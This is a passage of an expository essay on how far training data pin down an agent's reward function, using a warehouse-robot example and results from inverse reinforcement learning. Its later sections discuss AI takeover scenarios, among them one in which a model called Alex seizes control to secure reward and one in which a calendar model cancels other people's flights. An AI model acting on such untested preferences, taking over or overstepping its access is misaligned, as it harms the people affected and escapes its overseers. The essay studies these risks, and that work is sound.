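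These experiments measured how fast agents learn, not what they come to prefer, but they show that an exogenous reward can affect which policy an agent has when training stops. Such a reward can also change an agent's value estimates without affecting its behaviour. With the lamp on, a Q-learner trained with the lamp bonus will estimate the two routes at 11 and 10, while one trained without it will estimate them at 1 and 0. Both will drive to A.

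### A switch for the lamp

Now suppose the trainers install a switch at the dock that keeps the lamp on for the whole episode. Before it can see the lamp, the robot has to decide whether to press the switch, and if it does, it must give up the trip to A. The lamp is no longer exogenous, because its state depends on the robot's action.

With a bonus of 10, pressing the switch returns 10. Driving to A returns 1 plus an even chance of the bonus, or 1 + 5 = 6, so the robot presses. For a general bonus b, it presses if

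b > 1 + b/2,

which means b > 2. At exactly 2, the options tie.

The threshold depends on how likely the lamp is to be on already. If that probability is p, the robot presses the switch only if b > 1 / (1 − p). With the lamp on in 99% of episodes, the bonus would have to exceed 100, so the robot with a bonus of 10 would drive to A as before. If a robot could see the lamp before choosing, it would never press the switch when the lamp was on, but would press it for any bonus above 1 when the lamp was off.

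A robot that leaves the switch alone could have a bonus of 2, no interest in the lamp, or a strong dislike of it. To detect the dislike, the trainers would need a switch that turns the lamp off. A robot with a bonus of −10 would press that switch, because it would get 0 by pressing and 1 − 5 = −4 by driving to A. Before either switch existed, this robot and the one that likes the lamp had identical training records.

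As with the open door, these predictions depend on the robot reconsidering its plans when its options change. The Q-learner above has no estimate for pressing a switch it has never encountered, so it might ignore the switch even though its estimates include the bonus.

### Preferences that combine the lamp with the shelf

The robot might also care about the lamp because the lamp changes how much a shelf is worth to it. Suppose that A is worth 3 to the robot with the lamp off and −1 with the lamp on, while B and C are always worth 0. A robot that sees the lamp drives to A when it's off and to B when it's on, for an average return of 1.5. An observer can tell from these choices that the robot's preferences involve the lamp, even though the robot can't influence the lamp.

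A robot that can't see the lamp has to choose one route for both cases. Driving to A is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 1, so the robot always drives to A, just like a robot for which A is always worth 1. Values of 100 and −98 would also average 1 and produce the same behaviour. If the trainers later fitted a camera, these robots would behave differently, even though none had gained new influence over the world.

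We can check whether a preference about the lamp cancels out by comparing the gap between the routes at each lamp setting. With the simple bonus, A is ahead by 1 whether the lamp is on or off. Here, A is ahead by 3 with the lamp off and behind by 1 with it on, so no score for the lamp alone can explain this change in the gap.

The theorem still holds in this case because r_end may depend on x, but it removes less. If we added the bonus of 10 to these preferences, the returns with the lamp on would be 9 for A and 10 for the other route, and the robot would make the same choices. An observer can learn at most the gap between the routes at each setting, not how good or bad having the lamp on is for the robot.

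Even if a robot sees the lamp, its behavior may not reveal that its preferences depend on the lamp. If A were worth 3 with the lamp off and 0.5 with it on, an optimal robot would drive to A in both cases. The noisy robot's behavior would reveal the dependence, because it would go to A in 99.8% of episodes with the lamp off but in only 73% with it on.

Some models of exogenous features rule out such preferences from the start. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) assumes that exogenous factors affect neither the reward nor the endogenous factors. Its algorithm can therefore ignore most of what it observes, and the number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of factors. This saves many episodes if the other factors are irrelevant details such as ducks and ripples. But if a robot's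 value for A depends on the lamp, we would have to count the lamp as endogenous to use this model, even though the robot can't change it. A learner that discarded the lamp because it was uncontrollable would learn the same policy as the robot that can't see it, and would earn 1 per episode instead of 1.5.

### What the agent believes it can influence

So far the robot has known what the switch does. Suppose instead that it thinks the switch works with probability q, and that otherwise the lamp will be on half the time, as usual. It then expects qb + (1 − q)b/2 from pressing and 1 + b/2 from driving to A, so it presses if

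qb > 2.

A robot with a bonus of 10 that thinks the switch has a 10% chance of working drives to A, as does a robot that doesn't care about the lamp. Both do this even if the switch works perfectly. Conversely, a robot that is 90% sure that a disconnected switch works will press it, revealing a preference over something it cannot change.

The condition depends only on the product of q and b. A robot with a bonus of 4 and complete confidence in the switch makes the same choice here as a robot with a bonus of 40 and 10% confidence, because the product is 4 for both. An observer can't infer the bonus from the choice without knowing what the robot believes.

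An agent can easily be wrong about its influence because evidence of that influence may be hard to get. Efroni and colleagues point out that the data may fit several ways of dividing the factors into endogenous and exogenous, and that an action's effect may be too small to detect. If a lever raised the chance of the lamp being on from 50% to 51%, the robot would need about 20,000 episodes with the lever and 20,000 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. An action may also have a large effect, but only in a state that takes deliberate planning to reach.

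Delayed effects are also easy to miss. Suppose driving onto a floor plate turns the lamp on one move later. The lamp's next state then depends on where the robot already is, not on what it does next. A test that checks only for a link between the action and the lamp's next state would wrongly classify the lamp as exogenous. The stepwise algorithm of Dietterich and colleagues uses a similar test to find candidates, then checks each one against the rest of the state as well as the action before accepting it.

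If an agent wrongly believes it is powerless, that belief can also keep it from discovering the mistake. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) presents an algorithm for problems such as inventory control and energy storage that always takes the action that currently looks best. This can work because exogenous inputs follow the same course whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn about them without experimenting. The warehouse robot can learn how often the lamp is on in the same way, but it can't learn whether the switch works without pressing it. If the robot has a bonus of 10, always takes the option that looks best, and gives the switch a 10% chance of working, it will never press the switch, and its estimate will stay at 10%.

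We can distinguish disbelief from indifference by connecting the switch to something we already know the robot wants. Suppose that a working switch also delivers goods worth 3 to the robot. A robot that trusts the switch and doesn't care about the lamp now expects 3 from pressing and 1 from driving to A, so it presses. The robot with a bonus of 10 and 10% confidence in the switch expects 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.8 from pressing and 6 from driving to A, so it still doesn't press.

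## Changed environments: which ambiguities matter and which data removes them

In both examples, two robots with different preferences acted alike until the door was opened or the switch was installed, and differently afterward. So to judge whether an ambiguity does harm, we have to know how the environment will change as well as what the training data contain.

### When an ambiguity is harmless

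Skalse and colleagues say that a use of a reward function tolerates an ambiguity if the ambiguity cannot affect the result. As before, f(R) stands for everything a source of data would yield if R were the true reward function. Let g(R) be what somebody wants to work out from the reward function, such as the best route through a particular building. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions R and R′,

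f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

By this test, the robot's drives with the door shut are enough to find the best route when the door is shut, but not when it is open.

As long as the environment stays the same, most sources of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues show this for the trajectories of optimal and noisy agents, for exact returns, and for a noisy judge's comparisons. Comparisons from a judge who never makes mistakes are less useful. Suppose such a judge ranks three episodes worth 0, 1 and 3. The ranking would be the same if the best episode were worth only 1.5. But an even chance of the best or the worst episode is worth 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so we can't tell from the ranking whether to take this gamble or the middle episode for certain. We could tell from a noisy judge's error rates, because they depend on how far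 apart the episodes' values are.

Sometimes the user needs more than an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal agent's behaviour does not in general reveal how its reward function ranks the other policies. The robot that always drives to A might value the other route at 0.99 or at −1,000. The difference matters to anyone who uses the inferred reward function to train a second robot that will sometimes take a wrong turn. A noisy agent's complete policy does reveal the full ranking if the agent is noisy in the way the observer assumes and the environment doesn't change.

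### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, as in the lamp example. The potential Φ must be 0 in any state that ends an episode. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the method in 1999 and proved that it preserves optimal policies.

Give B a potential of 10 and every other place a potential of 0. The move from D to B then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. The move from B to C costs an extra 10, which counts as 9 because it comes one step later. The two changes cancel, and the route through B to C still returns 0. The same happens on any route, since the added terms are

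γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. What remains depends only on the starting state and is the same for all routes from there. Because this calculation doesn't use the dynamics, potential shaping is harmless after they change, as long as it covers every move the new building allows.

The proviso is easy to violate. Suppose an observer infers a table of rewards by place, with 9 for arriving at B and −10 for arriving at C. In the original warehouse, this table differs from the trainers' rewards only by potential shaping. Now the trainers reroute the road from B so that it ends at A instead of C. The detour through B to A returns 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.9 under the observer's table, so the robot should take it. But the detour returns only 0.9 under the trainers' rewards, less than the 1 for driving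 directly to A.

Full potential shaping would have subtracted 10 from the robot's reward whenever it left B, in any direction. The last leg to A would then be worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the detour would return 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, as it should. But the robot never drove from B to A in training, so the training data cannot show whether the subtraction applies to that move.

This also explains why the lamp bonus stopped being harmless once the robot had a switch. The bonus matched potential shaping with a potential of −10 at the dock with the lamp on. Full shaping would also subtract 9 from the reward for any move that leads to a lit dock, but no move did so in training. After the trainers install the switch, the robot can light the dock and collect the bonus without that deduction.

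### Scale

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant. The ranking of policies stays the same in any building and with any discount, so an agent that seeks the highest return acts as before.

The scale matters when somebody adds a separately chosen reward or penalty to the inferred rewards. Suppose the owner subtracts 2 for driving over a wet floor on the way to A. If A is worth 1 in the inferred reward function, the total is −1 and the robot should take the other route. If A is worth 3, the total is 1 and the robot should drive through the water. An observer who doesn't know how noisy the robot is cannot tell from its choices which value is right, because tripling every reward has the same effect on a noisy robot as tripling β.

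### Redistribution between outcomes

S′-redistribution shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes. In a warehouse with a slippery floor, for example, a drive towards A might end at A in 80% of episodes and in a puddle, W, in the other 20%. If the trainers give 1 for A and 0 for the puddle, the average reward is 0.8. Rewards of −1 for A and 8 for the puddle also average 0.8, so they lead to the same behaviour.

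Then somebody lays a mat, and the robot slips in only 10% of episodes.

| Rewards | Average with 20% slips | Average with 10% slips | Best route with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, W = 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | to A |
| A = −1, W = 8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | to B and C |

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. Take any training dynamics τ₁, any new dynamics τ₂, and any list of target values, one for each state and action. Some redistribution of the true rewards leaves every average under τ₁ unchanged and produces the target values under τ₂, wherever the two dynamics differ. For the slippery floor, we can see why by writing down the two conditions:

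0.8 R(A) + 0.2 R(W) = 0.8

0.9 R(A) + 0.1 R(W) = L

For any target L, the solution is R(A) = 2L − 0.8 and R(W) = 7.2 − 8L. The same method works in general because two different lists of probabilities, each adding up to 1, are never multiples of each other, so the two equations never conflict.

Many sources of data leave redistribution open, including the complete policies of optimal and noisy agents. Skalse and Abate prove that none of these sources can guarantee an optimal policy under any other dynamics, even if the dynamics change only slightly in a single state. On their scale from 0 to 1, the disagreement between the reward functions that still fit the data reaches 1.

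That worst case allows rewards of any size. If the mat reduced slips from 20% to 19.9%, the robot would switch routes only if it valued A below about −159 and the puddle above about 640. Assuming that no reward exceeds 10 would rule this out, but it would not rule out the rewards of −1 and 8 in the table. The assumption therefore helps with small changes in the dynamics but not with large ones.

The theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. The robot would then get 0.8 for setting off towards A, wherever it ended up. But this assumption about the robot's preferences may be false. If the robot does care about reaching A, the drive is worth 0.9 after somebody lays the mat, and an observer who makes the assumption will wrongly value it at 0.8.

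If rewards instead depend only on where the robot arrives, as in the original warehouse, a dry road to A would be enough to solve the problem. An observer could compare how often a noisy robot chooses the dry road, the slippery road and the road to B, and work out the gap in value between A and the puddle. The observer could then use that gap to predict the robot's choices for any chance of slipping.

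### A different discount

Sometimes an observer infers a reward function from an agent with one discount and uses it with another. Potential shaping is then no longer harmless, because its terms cancel only for the original discount. With the potential of 10 at B, the robot gets 9 for going to B and −10 for going on to C. If a second robot trains on these rewards with a discount γ₂, the route returns

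9 − 10γ₂.

At a discount of 0.9, this is 0. At 0.8 it is 1, the same as for the drive to A, and at any lower discount the robot goes to B. With the trainers' own rewards of 0 and 0, it would go to A at every discount.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any two different discounts, however close, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens in at least one state. As with redistribution, a small change in the discount does harm only if the rewards are large. At a discount of 0.89, the robot would change its route only if the potential at B exceeded 100.

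| What the data leave open | Same dynamics and discount | New dynamics | New discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Potential shaping | harmless | harmless if it covers the new moves | can change the best route |
| Redistribution | harmless | can change the best route | harmless |
| Rewards for unreachable moves | harmless | can change the best route | harmless |

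### Judging fragments of episodes

The judge in the earlier theorems compared whole episodes, all of which began at the dock. Skalse and colleagues also consider a judge who compares fragments. A fragment is any sequence of possible moves, starting anywhere. It can be a single move or contain no moves.

Theorem 3.8 shows that a noisy judge's comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible move, including moves that no training episode could reach. The empty fragment has a return of 0. So if the judge prefers a single move x to the empty fragment with probability p, then

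R(x) = (1/β) ln( p / (1 − p) ).

Suppose a judge with β = 2 watches an animation of a robot driving from one end of the yard to the other, and prefers it to the empty fragment only 12% of the time. The reward for this drive is then ½ ln(0.12 / 0.88), or about −1, which we can calculate without any robot entering the yard.

This method still leaves out the impossible move from the dock into the yard, unless the judge compares animations of a warehouse with an open door. If we instead assume that the reward depends only on where the robot arrives, we can learn the reward for entering the yard from a drive that ends there.

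The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge whose errors follow the formula exactly. If the drive were worth −100, the judge would prefer it to the empty fragment about once in 10⁸⁷ comparisons, so in practice we would learn only that the judge strongly dislikes it. We would learn even less from a judge who never erred. Those comparisons would show whether each move is better or worse than nothing and how the fragments rank, but generally not how much the fragments differ in value.

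Comparisons of fragments identify the judge's reward function, not the preferences of a robot trained on it. The trainers could turn the judge's answers into a scoring rule with exactly the right value for the yard, but if every training episode takes place behind the shut door, that value would affect the robot no more than the −1,000 did. To learn the robot's own value for the yard from comparisons, we would have to use the robot as the judge, and its answers would have to reflect the same preferences as its driving.

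### Watching the same agent in several environments

Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone whenever each rules out some reward function that the other allows. For example, exact returns of whole episodes reveal any redistribution, because the drive that ends in the puddle has its own return, but they don't reveal some kinds of potential shaping. The expected return of each action in each state reveals potential shaping but not redistribution. An observer with both kinds of data can rule out both ambiguities for reachable moves.

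Most sources from a single environment, however, leave similar things open. Data from several environments are more promising, and the rerouted road shows why. Assume again that rewards depend only on the place of arrival, and suppose a noisy robot has the same preferences in both buildings. From its choices, an observer can work out two gaps between routes:

original road: R(A) − R(B) − 0.9 R(C) = 1

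rerouted road: 0.1 R(A) − R(B) = 0.1

The observer's table with 9 for B and −10 for C satisfies the first equation but not the second. If it were right, then after the trainers reroute the road, a robot with β = 2 would drive straight to A about once in 50 million episodes. With the trainers' rewards, it does so in 55% of episodes. The only changes to the values of A, B and C that still satisfy both equations are those that raise the return of every route by the same amount. The yard does not appear in either equation, so its value could be anything.

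Villin and colleagues review earlier results on this problem. Cao and colleagues, and later Rolland and colleagues, showed that a noisy expert's policies in sufficiently different environments determine its reward function up to a constant. Two environments can be enough. Amin and colleagues showed that an observer who chooses the tasks can identify an expert's reward function if the expert reveals its whole policy in each task.

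Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then measured how different the environments have to be. In each environment, some changes to the reward function can't be detected by watching the expert, and these changes form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane. If the subspaces for two environments are nearly the same, a reward function inferred in one environment works well in the other. If they are far enough apart, watching the expert in both environments gives a reward function that works under any dynamics.

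Villin and colleagues note that these results on rewards require ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent eventually gets everywhere. A locked yard violates that condition, so we can't rely on the results for the warehouse with an open door, even though "any dynamics" seems to include it.

### Choosing the environments

Villin and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent reaches every state, and calculate the resulting error. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, r = θ·φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ of limited size. The expert is noisy to a known degree and has the same weights in every environment. The observer chooses, from a fixed set, the environment for each batch of demonstrations.

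For each environment P, they define an identifiable subspace U_P, which contains the directions in which changing the weights would affect the expert's behaviour in P. The joint identifiable subspace U combines these directions across all available environments. In the warehouse, the original road contributes one direction and the rerouted road another. Since the door is shut in both, no direction in U involves the yard.

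The algorithm begins with a warm-up, in which it cycles through the environments. After that, it selects the environment with the largest information gain,

g(P) = max over v in U of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH v).

H_P is the table of curvatures for P, H is the sum of these tables over all the environments used so far, and v is a direction in the space of weights. The gain is large if P is informative about a direction that earlier demonstrations barely covered. The gain also appears in the bound on how badly the current estimate could perform in P, so the observer can learn a lot from an environment where the estimate might still do badly.

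After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the two-part bound on the loss in a new environment P is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

d★ d_U / (nm) + g⊥(P) B².

In the first term, d_U is the number of dimensions of U, and d★ is another measure of dimension that increases with the randomness of the demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the observer kept cycling through the environments, their number would replace d_U in the guarantee, making it weaker when many environments are redundant.

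In the second term, B is the limit on the size of the weights, and g⊥(P) measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P depends on directions outside U. It is 0 for the training environments and positive for the warehouse with an open door. The algorithm starts every weight at 0 and never adjusts them in directions outside U, so it would assign the yard 0. If the expert had R₁₀₀, a robot using the estimate would drive to A and lose 99 in every episode. The observer can reduce this part of the loss only by adding an environment in which the expert can enter the yard.

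Demonstrations also cannot correct for a mistaken expert. If the expert falls short of the best policy for its own reward function, or the observer is wrong about the expert's noise, the bound gains a third term proportional to the expert's shortfall.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They also tested a method by Buening and colleagues, which looks for environments where the current estimate is likely to do worst. Each training set held ten environments. In one kind of set, the environments differed from one another by similar amounts, while in another, some were much more isolated than others. Every method received 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments outside the training set and averaged it over 20 runs.

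| Method | Loss × 100, evenly varied set | Loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Buening and colleagues | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferring rewards in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the set of environments was evenly varied, using ten instead of one cut the loss to about a sixth, and it hardly mattered how the observer chose them. Choosing well mattered more when the set was unevenly varied. Inferring a reward function in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's behaviour there. In these tests, inferring rewards had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments, though people often recommend it because rewards should transfer better than habits.

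Another experiment used sets of 100 mazes with 49 cells each, in which the expert looked for one of three goals. Without a warm-up, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to do as well across the set as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off all three goals. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it equally values all the cells it can reach. This demonstration is useful even though it contains no information about the goals behind the walls.

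These were small problems with simulated experts whose noise the observer knew exactly. Each state and action also had its own weight, so the algorithm could not use what it learned about one state to predict the value of another.

### What shared features can settle

Suppose instead that the robot's reward for arriving anywhere depends on just three features: how many parcels it delivers, how much noise it makes, and how much harm it does to outsiders, such as visitors to the warehouse. Then

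R = w₁ × parcels + w₂ × noise + w₃ × harm.

Arriving at A delivers 2 parcels and makes 2 units of noise. Arriving at C delivers 1 parcel and makes 2 units of noise. B has neither parcels nor noise. No visitor ever enters the warehouse during training, so harm is 0 everywhere. Substituting these features into the equations for the original and rerouted roads gives

1.1 w₁ + 0.2 w₂ = 1

0.2 w₁ + 0.2 w₂ = 0.1

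and the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. The robot gains 1 for each parcel and loses 0.5 for each unit of noise.

The observer can now predict how the robot values the yard. If entering it means delivering 3 parcels with 1 unit of noise and no harm, the yard is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the robot. No route led there in training, but this value follows from choices the robot made elsewhere. The robot will drive to the yard when the door opens.

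If a visitor stands in the aisle in front of A, the robot's usual drive would cause 1 unit of harm. The robot has been to A in every episode, but it values this drive at 1 + w₃, and w₃ can be anything.

| Weight on harm | A, empty aisle | Yard, no harm | A, visitor in the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1 | 2.5 | −999 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |

All three robots have the same training record. With the door shut and a visitor in the aisle, the robot with a weight of −1,000 takes the other route, while the remaining two drive into the visitor. Thousands more shelves and roads would not help the trainers distinguish these robots if harm were 0 on all of them. To learn about a feature's weight, trainers have to vary the feature, and visiting new states is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

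The feature also has to differ between the robot's options. If every route harmed the visitor equally, the harm would cancel out of the comparison, as the lamp bonus did. And the feature has to vary separately from the other features. If each unit of noise always came with a unit of harm, an observer could learn only the sum w₂ + w₃ from the robot's choices. The observer could then predict what the robot would do about a loud, harmful drive, but not a quiet, harmful one.

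The size of the incentive matters too if the robot isn't noisy. A robot that always refuses to drive through the visitor for a shelf worth 1 shows only that w₃ is below −1. It might still drive through the visitor for a delivery worth 10. To establish that w₃ is below −10, the trainers would have to offer it that delivery and see it refuse.

All of this assumes that only the three features count. R₁₀₀ doesn't fit the formula, because it assigns 100 to the yard regardless of the parcels and noise there. If we allow "being in the yard" as a fourth feature, it is 0 throughout training, just like harm, so training again leaves the yard's value undetermined. We can't learn from the robot's behaviour behind the shut door whether to include this feature.

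## From reward functions to the preferences of a trained AI

The theorems about the locked yard start from a reward function and work out how an agent that optimises it would behave. Nobody installs a reward function in a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs score well, and whatever the network then prefers is a by-product. To apply the theorems to such a system, we need a further argument:

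1. The AI has preferences over states of the world.
2. Training shapes these preferences only through the AI's behaviour on its training inputs.
3. Some of the preferences made no difference to that behaviour.
4. So training neither rewarded nor punished those preferences.

The conclusion implies that if the AI has a preference about something it couldn't reach, its good scores in training are no evidence that its trainers would want that preference. It doesn't imply that the AI has a preference about any particular thing it couldn't reach, or that such a preference would be harmful.

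### Preferences that the agent has never been able to act on

On a common account, to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to choose X when X and Y are the only options. An agent can have a disposition it never acts on, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The robot with R₁₀₀ therefore prefers the yard even while the door is shut, because it would drive there if somebody opened the door. Opening the door changes the building but not the robot, so it is clear what "would" means here.

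It is less clear for choices that could not arise at all. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome examines the view that no single preference is irrational, although some combinations are. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. These choices seem to go round in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home makes him look like a coward if he has turned down mountaineering, but not if he has turned down Rome. If we count these as two different outcomes, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

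1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking puts "home, having turned down Rome" above mountaineering. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between those two, because if he stays at home when mountaineering is on offer, he has turned down mountaineering.

Broome worries that people could split outcomes in this way whenever their choices looked inconsistent, so that any choices would pass as rational. James Dreier replied that we should ask whether Maurice really has the preference he can never act on. His choices make sense if he does and are irrational otherwise. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She always prefers mountaineering to staying at home, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Maurice and Mauricette make the same choice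 from every pair of options that anyone could offer them, even though their preferences differ over a pair that is impossible to offer.

Mamou and Dreier disagree about rationality, but both assume that a person can have such a preference. Leonard Savage's standard version of decision theory requires preferences of this kind. It assumes that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever the world is like, such as an act that gives you a sunny picnic even if it rains.

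If no choice can separate Maurice from Mauricette, we have to look at their reasons. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather live as an academic with an academic's characteristics than as a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. No one can choose between whole personalities, but Broome can explain his preference. He values knowledge, and an academic has a slight chance of making a worthwhile contribution to it. Economists call such preferences extended preferences. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue that these are easier to make sense of than others have supposed, but doubt that we can use them to judge whether one person is better off than another.

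Broome's love of knowledge also affects choices he can make, such as which job to take, so those choices are evidence for it. Similarly, the robot's choices among shelves are evidence about its preferences regarding the yard if it values the yard for its parcels, but not if it values the yard for its own sake.

Broome's main point is a warning about utility functions, the formulas that economists use to represent preferences. Suppose that your taste for comfort, c, over excitement, e, grows with your age, t. At any age, the formula

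U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

gives higher numbers to the combinations you prefer. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 3.85 at age 40 (using natural logarithms). That doesn't mean you would like to be older. The formula

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

ranks all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order as U at every age, yet it falls from 18.85 to 9.63 between the same two birthdays. Your age is a cause of your preferences, and neither formula represents any preference about age.

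We can misread the numbers in a learned reward in the same way. If a formula with a bonus of 10 for the lamp predicts everything a robot does, the 10 may only reflect how somebody wrote the formula. The bonus represents a preference about the lamp only if the robot would differ in some way without it, such as in what it would do if it had a switch for the lamp.

### Looking for preferences inside the network

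We might instead treat a preference as something inside the agent. On this account, the robot prefers the yard if part of its network represents the yard as valuable and would influence the robot's route once the door opened. An engineer might then be able to find the preference while the door was still shut.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested in a simple setting whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a simple boundary could separate, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and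 that so many different weights can realise the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. We could find out what each network had learned by running it on new points from both tasks and seeing which ones it sorted correctly. This would work unless one boundary happened to fit both tasks. So the weights contain the information, but in a form that these classifiers failed to use. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' inductive bias may be responsible, but they doubt it because both kinds of classifier failed. Raw weights are hard to compare in general, since a network's hidden units can swap places without changing its outputs. The networks also only sorted points, so they had no preferences over states of the world to find.

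Some agents may pursue a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice could reach a goal without representing it. A robot built like this might track how much of the drive to A it had completed. An engineer who searched its network for a stored preference about the yard would find none, but the robot might still act in a definite way when the door opened.

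### Preferences as descriptions

Rajcic and Søgaard regard attributing goals to a system as a way of describing it that an observer finds useful. MacDermott and colleagues had proposed measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard apply this measure to a mouse in a maze without cheese. No path leads to cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy for getting it. They argue that, without some qualification, the definition counts every agent as pursuing everything it cannot influence.

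MacDermott and colleagues had proved that their measure is 0 for any goal a system cannot affect, which seems to answer the objection. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a maze without cheese, 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so the mouse scores as well as a perfect cheese-seeker would.

With the warehouse door shut, the measure gives 0 for the yard whether the robot has R₀ or R₁₀₀. This correctly describes the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that neither robot cares about the yard. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point: "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

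They also imagine a stone that craves cheese. Since the stone can't move, it behaves just like a stone that craves nothing. If our only evidence for the robot's preference were its behaviour behind a shut door, we would have no more reason to say that it prefers the yard than that the stone craves cheese. But nothing in a stone would respond to cheese in any circumstances, whereas the robot has a working system for choosing routes, and the system that takes it to A would also take it into the yard.

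The four-step argument needs no more than a fact about what the AI would do with more options, and that attributing preferences to the AI helps us predict this behavior better. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that casts doubt on two common accounts of how a trained AI might seize control, illustrates this with a rat that has learned to take three steps and press a lever. If we put the rat six steps away, it might take three steps and paw at the air, or it might walk all the way to the lever. If we expect it to reach the lever, it helps to think of the rat as wanting something.

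The essay accepts that future AIs will have goals in this sense, but it questions whether they will have the same goals all the time. A user might ask a language model to make sure they arrive on time for a meeting next Thursday. While the model sets reminders for a sensible hour, it is pursuing an outcome several days away. In another conversation it investigates a scientific question, and the meeting doesn't affect what it does. The goal came from the prompt, and the model may have no standing preferences about the future.

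A model like this weakens the premise that the AI has preferences over states of the world, but the rest of the argument still applies to one prompt at a time. A model that has only managed a calendar might, with the same prompt, start cancelling other people's flights once it has access to an airline's booking system. To predict that an AI will pursue one outcome in every conversation, we must also assume that its preferences don't depend on context. The essay argues that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect ordinary training to produce such preferences.

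### Reward as a cause of preferences

Broome's distinction between causes and objects of preference also applies to reward. Trainers use rewards to change a network, and the network need not come to want rewards as a result. A simple learning rule called REINFORCE makes this clear. After each action, it changes the weights by

α × r × ∇ log π(a|s),

where α sets the size of the steps, r is the reward, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely.

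Suppose a new robot is equally likely to drive to A or B. A single weight z, which starts at 0, sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The robot drives to A and receives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the rule raises z by 0.5, which increases the probability of driving to A to 62%. If the robot had driven to B and on to C, it would have received 0 and z would not have changed. The rule does not require the robot to know that rewards exist.

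A robot could still learn to value its score. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* discusses a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which a company trains a capable model called Alex, which learns to maximise reward and later takes control to secure more of it. The essay objects that "reward" has no clear meaning outside training. Alex would have to reinterpret it as something that still exists after training, such as a number in a particular data centre, and would not have learned how to do this during training.

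The same problem would arise with the warehouse robot. If it has learned to value its score, it might value arriving at A, a high number in the trainers' log, or the approval of whoever is in charge. In training, driving to A achieves all three. The robot can't edit the log, so a preference for a high number there has never led it to do anything else. If it could edit the log, these preferences would lead to different actions.

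According to the essay, a system in Alex's position would probably fall back on the sort of behaviour its trainers used to reward, much as people who lose their religious faith don't go on trying to do what God would have wanted if he existed. This is a reasonable guess about how the system would generalise, but training doesn't settle the question, because Alex's rewards would have been the same either way.

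### How training changes preferences it never tests

It is easy to misread the claim that training neither rewarded nor punished a preference as the claim that training left it alone. Suppose that the robot has no separate value for each place. It estimates values from features, as in the earlier example where shelf A has 2 parcels and 2 units of noise and the yard has 3 parcels and 1 unit of noise. The weights on parcels and noise start at 0. After each arrival, the robot changes each weight by

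0.1 × (reward − estimate) × feature.

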